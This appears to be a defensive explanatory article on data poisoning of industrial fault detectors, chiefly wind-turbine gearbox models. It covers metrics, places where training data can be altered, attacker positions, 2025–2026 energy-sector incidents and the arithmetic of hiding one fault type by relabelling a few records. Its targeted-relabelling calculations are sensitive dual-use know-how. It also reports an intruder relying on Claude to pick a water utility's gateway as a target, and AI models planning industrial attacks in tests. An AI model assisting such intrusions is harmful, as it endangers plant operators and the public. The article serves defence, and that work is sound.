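# Data poisoning of industrial machine-learning models: how altered training data can make a detector miss faults

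## How a fault detector learns, and what poisoning changes

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. It matters in industry because operators of turbines, pumps, transformers and similar equipment use fault detectors, models that analyse equipment data and report wear, damage or abnormal operation. These models learn to recognise a worn bearing from old sensor readings and maintenance records, not from rules written by engineers, so a person who can change those records can change what the model treats as a fault. If the altered records present a failing bearing as healthy, the model will probably miss the next bearing that fails in the same way, even if every sensor is working and nobody is interfering with the plant at the time.

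A detector's failure to raise an alarm matters more now than it once would have. Afridi, Ahmad and Hassan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Based Prognostic Maintenance of Renewable Energy Systems*, describe two older approaches to maintenance: running a machine until it breaks, and inspecting it at fixed intervals whatever its state. In condition-based maintenance, operators instead monitor the machine's current behaviour and send people out when something looks abnormal. Part of the saving comes from doing fewer inspections, so a fault the detector misses is less likely to be found another way.

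### A gearbox and its records

Suppose an operator monitors a wind turbine's gearbox by oil temperature, vibration and power output. The gearbox steps up the slow turning of the rotor to the speed the generator needs. Rezazadeh (2021), in *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Based Monitoring*, puts it at about 13% of the capital cost of an onshore turbine and, citing earlier work, attributes 70% of gearbox failures to bearings and 26% to gears.

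Temperature and power readings come through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system operators use to monitor and control a plant. *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025) lists wind speed, lubricant pressure and rotor speed among the other signals that turbine SCADA systems record. A plant database called a historian stores the readings, often as ten-minute summaries. Rezazadeh's data contained about 521,000 records from five 2-megawatt turbines over 2016 and 2017. Vibration usually needs its own sensors on the gearbox housing, because a ten-minute average is too coarse to show a damaged gear tooth. Power readings help in interpreting temperature, since hot oil is normal at full output but not in a light breeze.

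A label is the recorded answer attached to a training record, such as "healthy" or "bearing worn". People assign the labels from inspection reports and repair orders, which are scarce. At one record every ten minutes, a machine produces about 26,000 records in six months, and a single inspection at the end may be the only evidence of its condition over that time. If the inspection finds wear, someone has to decide when the wear began. One entry in a maintenance system can therefore determine the labels of thousands of training records.

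### What each kind of detector learns

The most direct design is a wear classifier, which trains on records labelled healthy or worn. The model gives each record a score, say between 0 for healthy and 1 for worn. The training program computes a penalty, called the loss, for the difference between the score and the label, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. Repeating this produces a boundary between the two groups of records. For example, strong vibration at moderate power might fall on the worn side, while the same vibration at full power falls on the healthy side.

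*CEEMDAN-Based Multiscale CNN for Wind Turbine Gearbox Fault Detection* (Alagha, Khairuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that splits the signal into components that oscillate at different rates and passes these to a neural network. It reports an F1 score of 98.95% on real-world data. F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct. But such scores measure agreement with the labels, so they can stay just as high if one type of wear is mislabelled in both the training and test records.

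Many operators have too few recorded faults to train a classifier, so they usually use a normal-behaviour model, which is trained only on data believed healthy and reports departures from it. Rezazadeh built a simple one around the ratio of rotor speed to generator speed, which shifts slightly as gear teeth wear. The ratio means little when conditions keep changing, so he first sorted the records into six operating modes, such as idling and full production, and dropped the modes in which one speed predicted the other poorly. He then fitted a linear regression to the 2016 data and tracked the residual, the actual value minus the predicted one, through 2017. On one turbine the residual climbed gradually from about week 43, before anyone detected noise from the gearbox.

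The same turbine's residuals had also jumped in week 42 of 2016, which Rezazadeh takes as a clear sign of gearbox trouble. Because 2016 was the training year, the data that defined normal running for the model included an abnormal stretch, even though nobody had tampered with it. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), on energy losses in wind turbines, describes the difficulty of isolating truly normal data as "widely acknowledged but rarely resolved". A normal-behaviour model has no labels to contradict a bad record, so every record in its training data helps define what it treats as normal.

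A remaining-life regression instead estimates how long the gearbox has left. Afridi and colleagues call this prognosis, as opposed to diagnosis, which identifies a fault after it has occurred. The output and the training labels are both numbers of days. The operator calculates each label by subtracting the record's date from the date the part was replaced. If a crew replaced the bearing on 30 April, the record from 1 March gets the label 60. The model learns from many such histories how vibration and temperature change as the end of life approaches. All the labels in one history depend on the replacement date, so if the operator enters that date 30 days late, the label on every record from before the replacement overstates the bearing's remaining life by 30 days.

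### From score to alarm

The detector raises an alarm when the score from one of these models exceeds a threshold set by the operator. For example, if the normal-behaviour model predicts an oil temperature of 62°C for the current power and weather, and the thermometer reads 71°C, the residual is 9 degrees. With a threshold of 6 degrees, the alarm sounds. For a remaining-life regression, the alarm instead sounds when the prediction drops below the threshold, for instance 30 days.

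Working detectors often add some patience, so that a brief spike does not wake anyone. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, use a rule of this kind for detectors that look for cyberattacks, not wear. At each moment *k* the residual *r*ₖ is the largest gap, across all sensors, between the predicted and the actual value. The detector then looks at a window of recent moments and raises an alarm only if

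min(*r*ₖ over the window) > τ,

where τ is the threshold. Every moment in the window has to exceed it. One quiet moment cancels the alarm.

The threshold usually comes from data as well, so bad data can also affect the detector through its threshold. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained eleven normal-only detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed, again to find cyberattacks. The detectors define normality differently. One measures the distance from a new reading to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data, while another compresses each reading and checks how well it can rebuild the original. For all eleven, the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of labelled readings that included attacks. A model that trains only on normal data may therefore still depend on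 labelled faults for its alarm level. The researchers deliberately kept the labelled set clean, and they note that detectors in a real plant, where the same error can spread through all the data, may perform worse.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a fleet of 27 turbines produces 10,000 daily gearbox records in about a year, and inspections later confirm wear on the days covered by 100 of those records. These counts are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

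| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox worn (100 records) | 60 | 40 |
| Gearbox healthy (9,900 records) | 30 | 9,870 |

Recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The miss rate is the rest, 40%; engineers also call it the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, 60 out of 90, or 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

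F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.63.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot have a high F1 if either is low.

Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector gets right, is 9,930 out of 10,000, or 99.3%, even though the detector misses four faults in ten. When faults are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the healthy records. A program that never raises an alarm would get all 9,900 healthy records right and all 100 worn ones wrong, for an accuracy of 99% and a miss rate of 100%.

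F1 is better, but it can also hide differences in the miss rate. In the tests by Ozbek and colleagues, before any contamination, two detectors had nearly the same F1 (0.876 and 0.874), but one missed 14% of the attack readings and the other missed 20%. Across all eleven detectors, the miss rate ranged from 14% to 42%. These figures are for cyberattacks on a water plant and should not be applied to gearboxes, but they are a reason to ask for the miss rate before approving a detector.

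### Poisoning and its near relatives

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying records. An evasion attack instead alters the readings that a trained model receives, so that a particular fault or attack scores below the threshold. Evasion stops working when the attacker stops altering the readings, but a poisoned model keeps missing the fault on unaltered readings until someone finds the bad records and retrains it.

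Evasion can also be difficult. Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls only a few sensors may struggle to do serious physical damage while keeping the whole pattern of readings plausible, and that poisoning becomes attractive in this situation.

An attacker can send false readings to a running plant to mislead its controller rather than the fault detector. In an example from the same paper, a forged signal shows a full tank as nearly empty, and the controller lets it overflow. An unpoisoned detector would raise an alarm because the forged level is so unusual. The attack counts as evasion if the attacker shapes the signal to avoid that alarm. It becomes poisoning if the forged readings enter the historian and are then used in the next round of training.

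Honest mistakes are harder to distinguish from poisoning, because the same altered data has the same effect on the model whether or not anyone intended it. Ozbek and colleagues describe how attack data can end up in an archive of normal operation through ordinary errors, such as missing labels, event times that do not match the sensor clock, and careless merging of exported files. Contamination means the presence of fault or attack records in data treated as normal, whether through malice or by mistake. The 2016 gearbox data was contaminated by mistake. Mistakes are often scattered at random, while an attacker concentrates on one fault, but a technician who habitually writes "no fault found" for the same noisy bearing produces a pattern that looks just like an attack.

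Drift is the gradual, accurately recorded change in a plant's data as seasons, loads and equipment change. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two datasets collected from one testbed at different times, where drift had made a detector trained on the older data useless. The remedy was to retrain on newer data, but retraining also gives an attacker an opportunity to poison the detector.

### Where the idea came from

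Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attack emails were correctly labelled as spam, but they contained long lists of ordinary words. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to misclassify legitimate mail that used them. *Antidote*, by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), studied how manipulated training data makes network monitors that learn normal traffic miss later attacks, which is close to the gearbox problem. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* tested a standard method for drawing a boundary between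 two classes. Adding one carefully computed image to a training set of 100 handwritten digits raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in their example runs. In 2020, Kravchik and colleagues applied poisoning to industrial control systems, in what they describe as the first such attack on neural-network detectors that retrain on plant data.

### Flooding the operator or hiding one fault

The spam attack worked by producing false alarms. Nelson and colleagues distinguish such attacks from those that let bad messages through, and attacks on everything from attacks on one chosen target. For the gearbox detector in the table, one poisoning could raise the number of false alarms from 30 to 600, while another could hide a single type of bearing damage and lower the number of faults caught from 60 to 55.

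| | Faults caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | 60 | 30 | 99.30% | 67% | 40% | 0.63 |
| Flooded with false alarms | 60 | 600 | 93.60% | 9% | 40% | 0.16 |
| One fault type hidden | 55 | 30 | 99.25% | 65% | 45% | 0.59 |

The flood of false alarms is obvious within days, but it can still do damage because people switch off a device that keeps raising them. Nelson and colleagues expected victims of their broad attack to disable the spam filter and so receive all the spam. A crew that has climbed the tower twenty times for nothing may also switch off a gearbox alarm, but at least they know that something is wrong with the detector.

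Hiding one fault barely changes the overall metrics. The miss rate for that type of bearing damage rises from zero to 100%, but accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, and F1 changes by an amount that could easily come from using a different sample of test records. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in standard metrics, while targeted ones are "notoriously challenging to defend against". But they classify the industrial attack by Kravchik and colleagues under "availability", alongside attacks that degrade a whole model, even though it causes the detector to miss real attacks. Kravchik and colleagues count their attack as successful only if the poisoned detector also raises no false alarms on normal data.

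False alarms also leave more evidence than missed faults. Each false alarm sends someone to inspect a healthy gearbox, and the record of that visit shows that the detector was wrong. A missed fault prompts no inspection, so the first sign may be the breakdown itself. Even then, five more missed faults may not prompt anyone to look for a cause, because the clean detector already missed 40 in the year.

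## Finding where training data can be altered

A gearbox reading passes through about eight places on its way to the training set, and someone can change it at each one. Most of the people with this access need it. A control engineer needs to correct badly scaled sensors, and a data analyst needs to delete impossible values. To protect a fault detector, an operator therefore needs to know who has access, what each person could change, and where a change would show up afterwards.

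### One reading, from the oil to the training set

Suppose the turbine in the earlier alarm example recorded its oil temperature of 71°C at 02:10 on 3 March. The sensor contains platinum, whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. In a common type of sensor, the resistance is about 127.5 ohms at 71°C. The turbine's controller, a small industrial computer that also runs the oil cooler, converts the resistance to degrees. SCADA collects the value every second or so and shows it to the operators. The historian then stores the average of 600 of these values as a single number for the ten minutes.

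Every few months an analyst exports the historian's records to a file, and a short cleaning script removes gaps, duplicates and impossible values. Someone then labels the data using the work orders, which record what each maintenance crew found and did. The labeled file is the training set.

Altering data takes less effort further along this path. To raise the stored temperature for those ten minutes by 9 degrees, someone at the sensor has to raise all 600 readings by 9 degrees, or fewer readings by a larger amount. In the historian, they only have to change one number. In the cleaning script, one line can affect every record from every turbine. For example, a rule that deletes oil temperatures above 70°C as "sensor errors" can pass for routine cleaning while removing the records of hot running that a wear classifier needs as examples of wear. The effect of an alteration also depends on the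 kind of detector. The same rule would probably make a normal-behaviour model more sensitive, because its training data would contain no hot oil.

The table below covers all eight places. Its entries are inferred from how these systems usually work, but plants differ, so the last column is for the reader's own answers. A useful answer there is a named account and the location of a log, rather than "IT department". Three rows mention a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes.

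| Place (network level) | Who can usually write to it | What an alteration would change | Evidence it could leave | Your plant: which accounts, and where is the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and wiring (0) | Technicians; anyone who can reach the sensor | Every later copy of the reading, and the way the controller runs the machine | Disagreement with nearby sensors; a failed calibration check | |
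| Controller (1) | Control engineers; the turbine maker's remote service staff | The conversion to degrees, and so every reading from then on | A difference between the running program and the approved copy; the controller's event log | |
| SCADA server (2) | SCADA engineers; the SCADA supplier | Values on the operators' screens and values on their way to the historian | Disagreement with the controller's own values; the configuration log | |
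| Historian (3) | Historian administrators; any program with write permission | Any stored reading, including readings from years ago | The edit log, if someone has switched it on; disagreement with backups or earlier exports | |
| Export (3 to 4) | The analyst who runs it; anyone with access to the shared folder | Which turbines, dates and signals reach the model, and the values in the file | A different row count or checksum when a second person repeats the export | |
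| Cleaning script (usually 4) | Data analysts; anyone who can change the code | Which records the script drops, fills in or rescales | The code's version history; an unusual number of dropped records for one turbine or month; a changed checksum | |
| Label (usually 4) | Technicians, maintenance planners, and whoever turns work orders into labels | Whether weeks of records count as healthy or worn | The work order's edit history; disagreement with photographs, parts orders or oil tests | |
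| Training set (4, or a supplier's cloud) | Data scientists; the model's supplier | Any reading or label | A changed checksum; disagreement with a set rebuilt from the historian | |

Most of this evidence is a difference between two copies of the same information, so it exists only if the operator keeps the second copy. An attacker who can write to both copies can remove the difference. Likewise, if the historian's administrator can clear the edit log, the log is weak evidence of what the administrator did.

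### Where training data sits in the Purdue model

The level numbers in the table come from the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into layers, with the machinery at the bottom and the offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, uses the model to show where AI fits. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

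Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, which CISA identifies as a source of training data. Level 1 holds the controllers, some of which now run small models trained elsewhere. SCADA and the operators' screens are at level 2, where a model may look for early signs of equipment trouble. Historians are at level 3, where CISA also places predictive maintenance models, which analyse the historian's data to predict which equipment will need work. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. CISA expects language models there, possibly working on data that the plant has exported.

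A gearbox detector can therefore run at level 3 on data that began at level 0. CISA's table does not include labels, but many companies keep the work orders that supply them in ordinary business software. That would put the labels at level 4, on a network where far more people have accounts and phishing emails arrive. A plant can have excellent security around its controllers and still take its labels, which define what counts as worn, from a system that a few hundred office staff can edit.

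CISA recommends "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. This stops an intruder in the AI system from reaching the turbine, but an intruder in the office network could still edit the data after it leaves the plant.

CISA tells operators to know where they store training data, who can view or change it, and how AI vendors gain access to it, especially from abroad or through the cloud. It also asks them to protect against "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". This advice is sound but general. CISA's worked example is a fictional system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and its requirements include a log of every access or change to the collected data. But the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, not a generator failing without warning. Its success measures are 25% less downtime, 15%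 lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, with no miss rate. CISA does ask operators elsewhere to know how many false negatives to expect, and anyone who copies the example should add that figure.

### Four positions an attacker could hold

An attacker who wants to falsify a sensor's readings needs access to the device, its wiring or the network that carries its signal. The controller complicates the attack because it acts on the same false readings as the detector. Suppose a turbine's gearbox runs at 62°C when healthy, and the attacker wants the detector to learn that 71°C is normal. The sensor has to read 9 degrees too high for weeks while the gearbox is healthy, but the controller responds by running the oil cooler harder. If that lowers the real temperature to 58°C, the false reading falls to 67°C, and the attacker has to add 13 degrees to bring it back to 71°C.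 If the false reading goes above the controller's limit, the turbine cuts its power or stops, and someone comes to inspect it.

The false temperature also has to agree with all the other recorded data, such as the power output, the weather and the cooler's running hours. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) makes a similar point about electrical grids, where altered data must be physically plausible and follow the communication protocol to be realistic. But the constraint is weaker for a sensor that no controller uses. Vibration sensors added to a gearbox for condition monitoring often feed only the detector, so a false reading may not affect how the turbine runs.

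An intruder can alter readings stored in the historian. By the time a reading gets there, the controller has already acted on the true value, so the turbine runs normally and only the record is wrong. The intruder needs an account with write permission and must know which of perhaps thousands of signals the model uses, which dates the next export will cover, and what the fault they want to hide looks like in the data.

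The historian can supply much of that knowledge, because it holds years of readings, including those from past failures. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage. In experiments on smart-grid testbeds, Sánchez Collado found that explanation tools, which show operators which signals led to an alarm, also reduce an attacker's uncertainty and make data poisoning more efficient. The experiments covered models for intrusion detection and power quality, among others, but not gearbox wear.

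**An insider who edits work orders** needs no stolen password and does not have to alter any readings. Suppose an inspection on 1 April finds a worn bearing, and engineers conclude from the vibration record that the wear began on 1 February. If someone changes the starting date to 1 April, the labels on 59 days of ten-minute records, 8,496 in all, change from worn to healthy. The insider has to know how the bearing failed, which is part of the job, but may not know that a model learns from the work orders. A technician who wants to hide a skipped inspection could therefore cause the same damage as a saboteur. The best evidence against a false work order is often outside the maintenance system, such as an invoice for a new bearing that the crew supposedly did not need.

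**An outside data supplier** could alter training data without access to the plant. Operators with few recorded faults may obtain examples from a turbine maker or a service company that looks after many fleets. The operator's own staff load the file, so the plant's logs show only a routine import by an authorised employee. The supplier may also know the gearbox better than the operator does, which makes a false label hard to challenge. A maker that pays for repairs under warranty has a reason to describe early wear as normal. A hacker inside the supplier's network could also change the file. CISA tells operators to ask vendors about the AI features in their products, the connections those products need and the vendor's use of the operator's data, but its list does not include fault data that a vendor supplies. Operators can check a sample of the labels by asking for the raw readings and inspection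 reports behind them. Signatures can show whether a file has changed since it left the supplier.

### Whether anyone has done it

None of the intrusions described below is confirmed to have poisoned an industrial model. This is only weak evidence that such poisoning has never happened, because investigators usually start from visible damage, and a breakdown after a missed fault looks like ordinary wear.

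In a survey described in *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), a market research firm asked 3,001 people who work in information security in the UK and US which types of incident their business had experienced in the last 12 months, and 26% reported data poisoning. IO (2025), a company that sells compliance software, announced this widely publicised figure as the share of surveyed organisations that had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning". The figure is based on survey answers, not investigated cases, and Muncaster connects it to companies building their own systems on language models, not to equipment monitoring.

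The survey's other answers make the 26% figure harder to believe. Only 19% reported ransomware, which victims notice because it comes with a demand for money, while even specialists find poisoning difficult to notice. The share of organisations reporting no data-protection fines rose from 0% in the 2024 survey to 29% in 2025. Taken literally, this would mean every organisation in the earlier survey had been fined, so a change in the questions or the sample is a more likely explanation. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports that 35% of European organisations could not say whether an AI-powered attack had hit them. That question was different, but the result shows how little a security team may know about attacks that leave few traces. The 26% figure should not go into a plant's risk assessment.

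#### What intruders reached in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on the energy sector give a better idea of how far along the data path an intruder can get. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team that investigated, describes the damage at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The attackers reached remote terminal units, which collect a site's readings and pass them to a distant control centre. They also reached protection relays, the computers that run operators' screens, and the devices that link older equipment to the network. Many of these still had their default passwords. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity.

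The attackers controlled equipment at levels 1 and 2 in the table, which readings pass through. They could perhaps have falsified those readings, but they chose to break the equipment. CERT Polska calls all of that day's attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

The attackers had time for a less noticeable attack. They had changed settings on some of the operator-screen computers on 8 December, three weeks before the attack. At a large heat and power plant attacked on the same day, investigators found signs of intrusion going back to March 2025, including access to machines with "scada" in their names. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the earlier and later activity came from the same group. Someone with that much time in a network could learn how a company collects and exports its data.

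The attackers also got into a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents, by a method that CERT Polska believes nobody had seen before. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm's cellular router, through a private mobile network run by the grid operator, to a controller inside the plant. They spent about a week exploring the plant's network, then stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

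Contractors were working at the plant on the day of the shutdown, and the staff first assumed that the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. If CERT Polska had not suspected an attack, the shutdown could have gone into the maintenance records as a contractor's error, and any model trained on those records would have learned from a false label that no attacker had tried to create. The staff also reset the controllers to their factory settings to get the plant running again. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. An operator who plans to rely on a controller's event log, as the table suggests, should keep a copy elsewhere.

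In the United States, intruders have come closer to altering data. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory last updated in July, describes attackers who disrupted controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens. The part of the advisory quoted in Security Affairs' *Iran-Linked Actors Breach Are Targeting US Water and Energy Control Systems* lists the energy sector among the targets. CPO Magazine reports that in one attack the hackers turned off critical alarms so that controllers would fail without the operators knowing.

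If an attacker changes only the value displayed on a screen, the historian keeps the true reading and the training data is unaffected. But if the attacker changes the controller's program so that it sends out a wrong value, the historian stores that value, and the next export may carry it into the training set. After an intrusion of this kind, an operator should therefore keep data from the affected period out of the training set until someone has compared the historian with an independent measurement.

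The nearest precedent for quiet corruption is Fast16, malware with core components from 2005. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. It altered the results of engineering simulations without any visible error. One of its triggers worked only in simulations of materials compressed to the densities found in a nuclear weapon, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Fast16 shows that at least one group was willing to use years of expertise to make engineers trust wrong numbers, although it did not touch any model's training data.

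#### How much skill it takes

The need for that expertise has been the main obstacle for attackers. Help Net Security, summarising Kaspersky's review of about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026, compares two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration opened the right valves and destroyed the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to cause damage. Poisoning a fault detector requires knowledge of both the machine and how the operator builds the detector's training set.

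AI is making some of this knowledge easier to get. Help Net Security describes an attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, by an intruder who was looking for data to steal and relied on Anthropic's Claude for much of the work. Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target. An attempt to get through it by guessing passwords failed, and investigators found no sign that the intruder saw anything behind it. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports an August 2026 warning from US officials that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure. Experts told Sabin that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers break in, but had reduced the time and expertise they need.

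Tests support this, though results vary widely between models. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Across 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded 18% to 32% of the time, and the best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded 36% of the time. Frenos sells security products, and a good plan does not guarantee a successful attack, but the three models with success rates near 90% are already capable planners.

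*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models released up to February 2026 on attacks against simulated networks, including a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and a 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reports that performance rose steadily each time the computing power available to a model was multiplied, with no plateau. Newer models are probably better at these attacks.

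Neither study tested a model on poisoning a fault detector. But a language model can provide the kind of knowledge that an intruder in the historian lacks, such as which signals change when a bearing wears. It is much less likely to have information about when a particular company retrains its detector, though the intruder might find that in the company's files. The attackers in Poland took emails and documents about SCADA systems and technical work from cloud accounts.

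#### Who would bother

An attacker may be able to stop a turbine in less than two weeks. At the smaller Polish plant, the shutdown came 11 days after the attackers began exploring the network. Poisoning takes much longer to cause damage, if it ever does, because the operator has to retrain on the altered data and the gearbox then has to wear in the way the attacker chose, which may take years. This delay probably rules out most criminals and most groups that want publicity, but it does not rule out the persistent, well-resourced and often state-level attackers that Sánchez Collado assumes for the energy sector, especially if the target is hard to replace, such as a large transformer.

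For most operators, a false label from someone who already has an account is probably the more likely problem. It takes no hacking, and the motive can be as ordinary as a missed inspection or a warranty dispute. This judgement is based on access and motive, because none of the incident reports or surveys above include counts of such cases, but it is a good reason to fill in the label row of the table first.

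## When worn equipment is labelled healthy

Changing labels leaves every sensor reading as it was, so the data still looks right on a graph. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, lists this as an advantage for the attacker. The damage depends mostly on which labels are changed. Wrong labels scattered at random may do little harm, but a few dozen on the same kind of fault can stop the model from detecting that fault at all.

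### Wrong labels scattered at random

Suppose a wear classifier uses only the strength of a gearbox's vibration. Healthy gearboxes average 2 on some scale and worn ones average 4, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the training set contains equal numbers of each. The two bell curves cross at 3, so a well-trained classifier puts its boundary there. About 2.3% of worn gearboxes vibrate less than that, so the classifier misses them, and about 2.3% of healthy ones vibrate more and cause false alarms.

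Now someone relabels a share *f* of the worn records as healthy, picking them at random. If *p* is the true share of worn records at some vibration level, only (1 − *f*)*p* of the records there still have the label "worn". A classifier that follows the majority will move its boundary up to the level where (1 − *f*)*p* = ½. At that level there are 1/(1 − 2*f*) truly worn records for every healthy one. With these two bell curves, the ratio of worn to healthy records at vibration *x* is e^(8(*x* − 3)), so

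boundary = 3 + ln(1/(1 − 2*f*)) / 8.

| Worn records relabelled | Boundary | Worn gearboxes missed | Healthy gearboxes causing false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 3.06 | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 3.20 | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 45% | 3.29 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 49% | 3.49 | 15.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | none | 100% | 0% |

Relabelling 40% of the worn records as healthy changes one label in five across the whole training set, yet the miss rate only rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. Most worn gearboxes vibrate at around 4, where there are almost no healthy ones, so worn labels still outnumber healthy ones there by about 60 to 40. When 50% are relabelled, the miss rate jumps to 100%, because worn labels no longer outnumber healthy ones at any vibration level and the classifier never raises an alarm.

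The least realistic assumption is that healthy and worn records are equally common. If only 2% of the records are worn, the boundary is 3.49 and the miss rate is 15% even with clean labels. Relabelling 40% of the worn records as healthy, which changes only 0.8% of all labels, raises the boundary to 3.69 and the miss rate to 27%. The operator can recover much of this loss by lowering the threshold, because the classifier still gives worn gearboxes higher scores than healthy ones.

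The formula also assumes that the model learns the share of "worn" labels at each vibration level, but a large neural network can instead memorise individual records, including those with wrong labels. Rombach, Michau and Fink (2020), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels using a simulated air-handling unit, the machine that heats, cools and circulates a building's air. Their data consisted of 1,247 half-hour windows from 15 sensors. About half were healthy, and the rest had a leaking heating valve, a stuck cooling valve or a stuck air damper. They flipped training labels at random in both directions and tested the model against correct labels. Accuracy was 94% with no wrong labels, and fell to 90%, 83%, 79% and 63% when 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels were wrong.

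If a model follows the majority label, flips in both directions should cancel out and leave its decision boundary where it was. Most of this loss therefore probably comes from memorising wrong labels. When 40% of the labels are wrong, a model that copied the label of the most similar training record would be wrong about 40% of the time, which is close to the measured result.

*Deep Fault Diagnosis for Rotating Machinery with Scarce Labeled Samples* (2019) describes a milder case. Giving random fault categories to one-eighth of the training samples lowered a neural network's accuracy from 97% to 92.6%. The network still matched all its training labels, including the random ones. Both studies report accuracy but not the miss rate, so they do not show how many extra faults went undetected.

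### Wrong labels on a single fault

Suppose a training set has 10,000 records, of which 200 come from worn equipment, and 40 of those 200 show early bearing wear. These 40 look identical to the model and unlike every other record. If someone relabels 21 of them as healthy, changing 0.21% of the labels in the set, that pattern will have 21 healthy labels and 19 worn ones. A model that follows the majority will then treat all early bearing wear as healthy.

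The model misses all early bearing wear, which is 20% of all wear, but if it classifies every other record correctly, its accuracy is still 99.6% (9,960 out of 10,000). If the test labels contain the same errors, the 21 relabelled records count as correct and the accuracy appears to be 99.81%. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that victims may discover flipped labels through abnormal test errors. That could work for heavy random flipping, but an accuracy of 99.6% would not look abnormal.

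In real data, the attacker might need to relabel more or fewer than 21 records. If ten healthy records also look like early bearing wear, relabelling 16 is enough. If the operator sets the alarm to sound at a score of 0.3 or more, instead of following the majority, the attacker must relabel 29 of the 40.

Many engineers also give rare faults extra weight in training. In *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used data in which only 1.1% of records preceded a fault. They balanced the two groups by creating synthetic fault records from similar real ones. In the bearing example, this would multiply each remaining worn record about 55 times, so the 19 correct labels would outweigh the 21 wrong ones by roughly 1,000 to 21. The attacker would then have to relabel all 40 worn records, which is still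 only 0.4% of the data.

Real bearing wear is gradual. Its earliest stage looks almost healthy and its later stages look like other damage, so a poisoned model would probably still detect the worst cases. A network that memorises its training records might detect some early cases and miss others, depending on which record each case most resembles.

Real datasets can contain small groups of fault records. *Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis with Intrinsic Time-scale Decomposition and XGBoost Classifier* (2021) uses the gases dissolved in transformer oil to distinguish six kinds of fault. Only 21 of its 376 records are for overheating between 300°C and 700°C. If those 21 looked alike, relabelling 11 of them, a majority, as milder overheating below 300°C would hide the whole group by changing 2.9% of the dataset's labels. This example is only arithmetic, since the study did not test poisoning.

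The attacker may not need to know much about the model. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies label changes meant to alter a single prediction, such as the decision on the attacker's own loan application, and assumes the attacker doesn't know how the victim trains the model. In the bearing example, knowing which records correspond to the fault would be enough.

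### Correct labels on altered measurements

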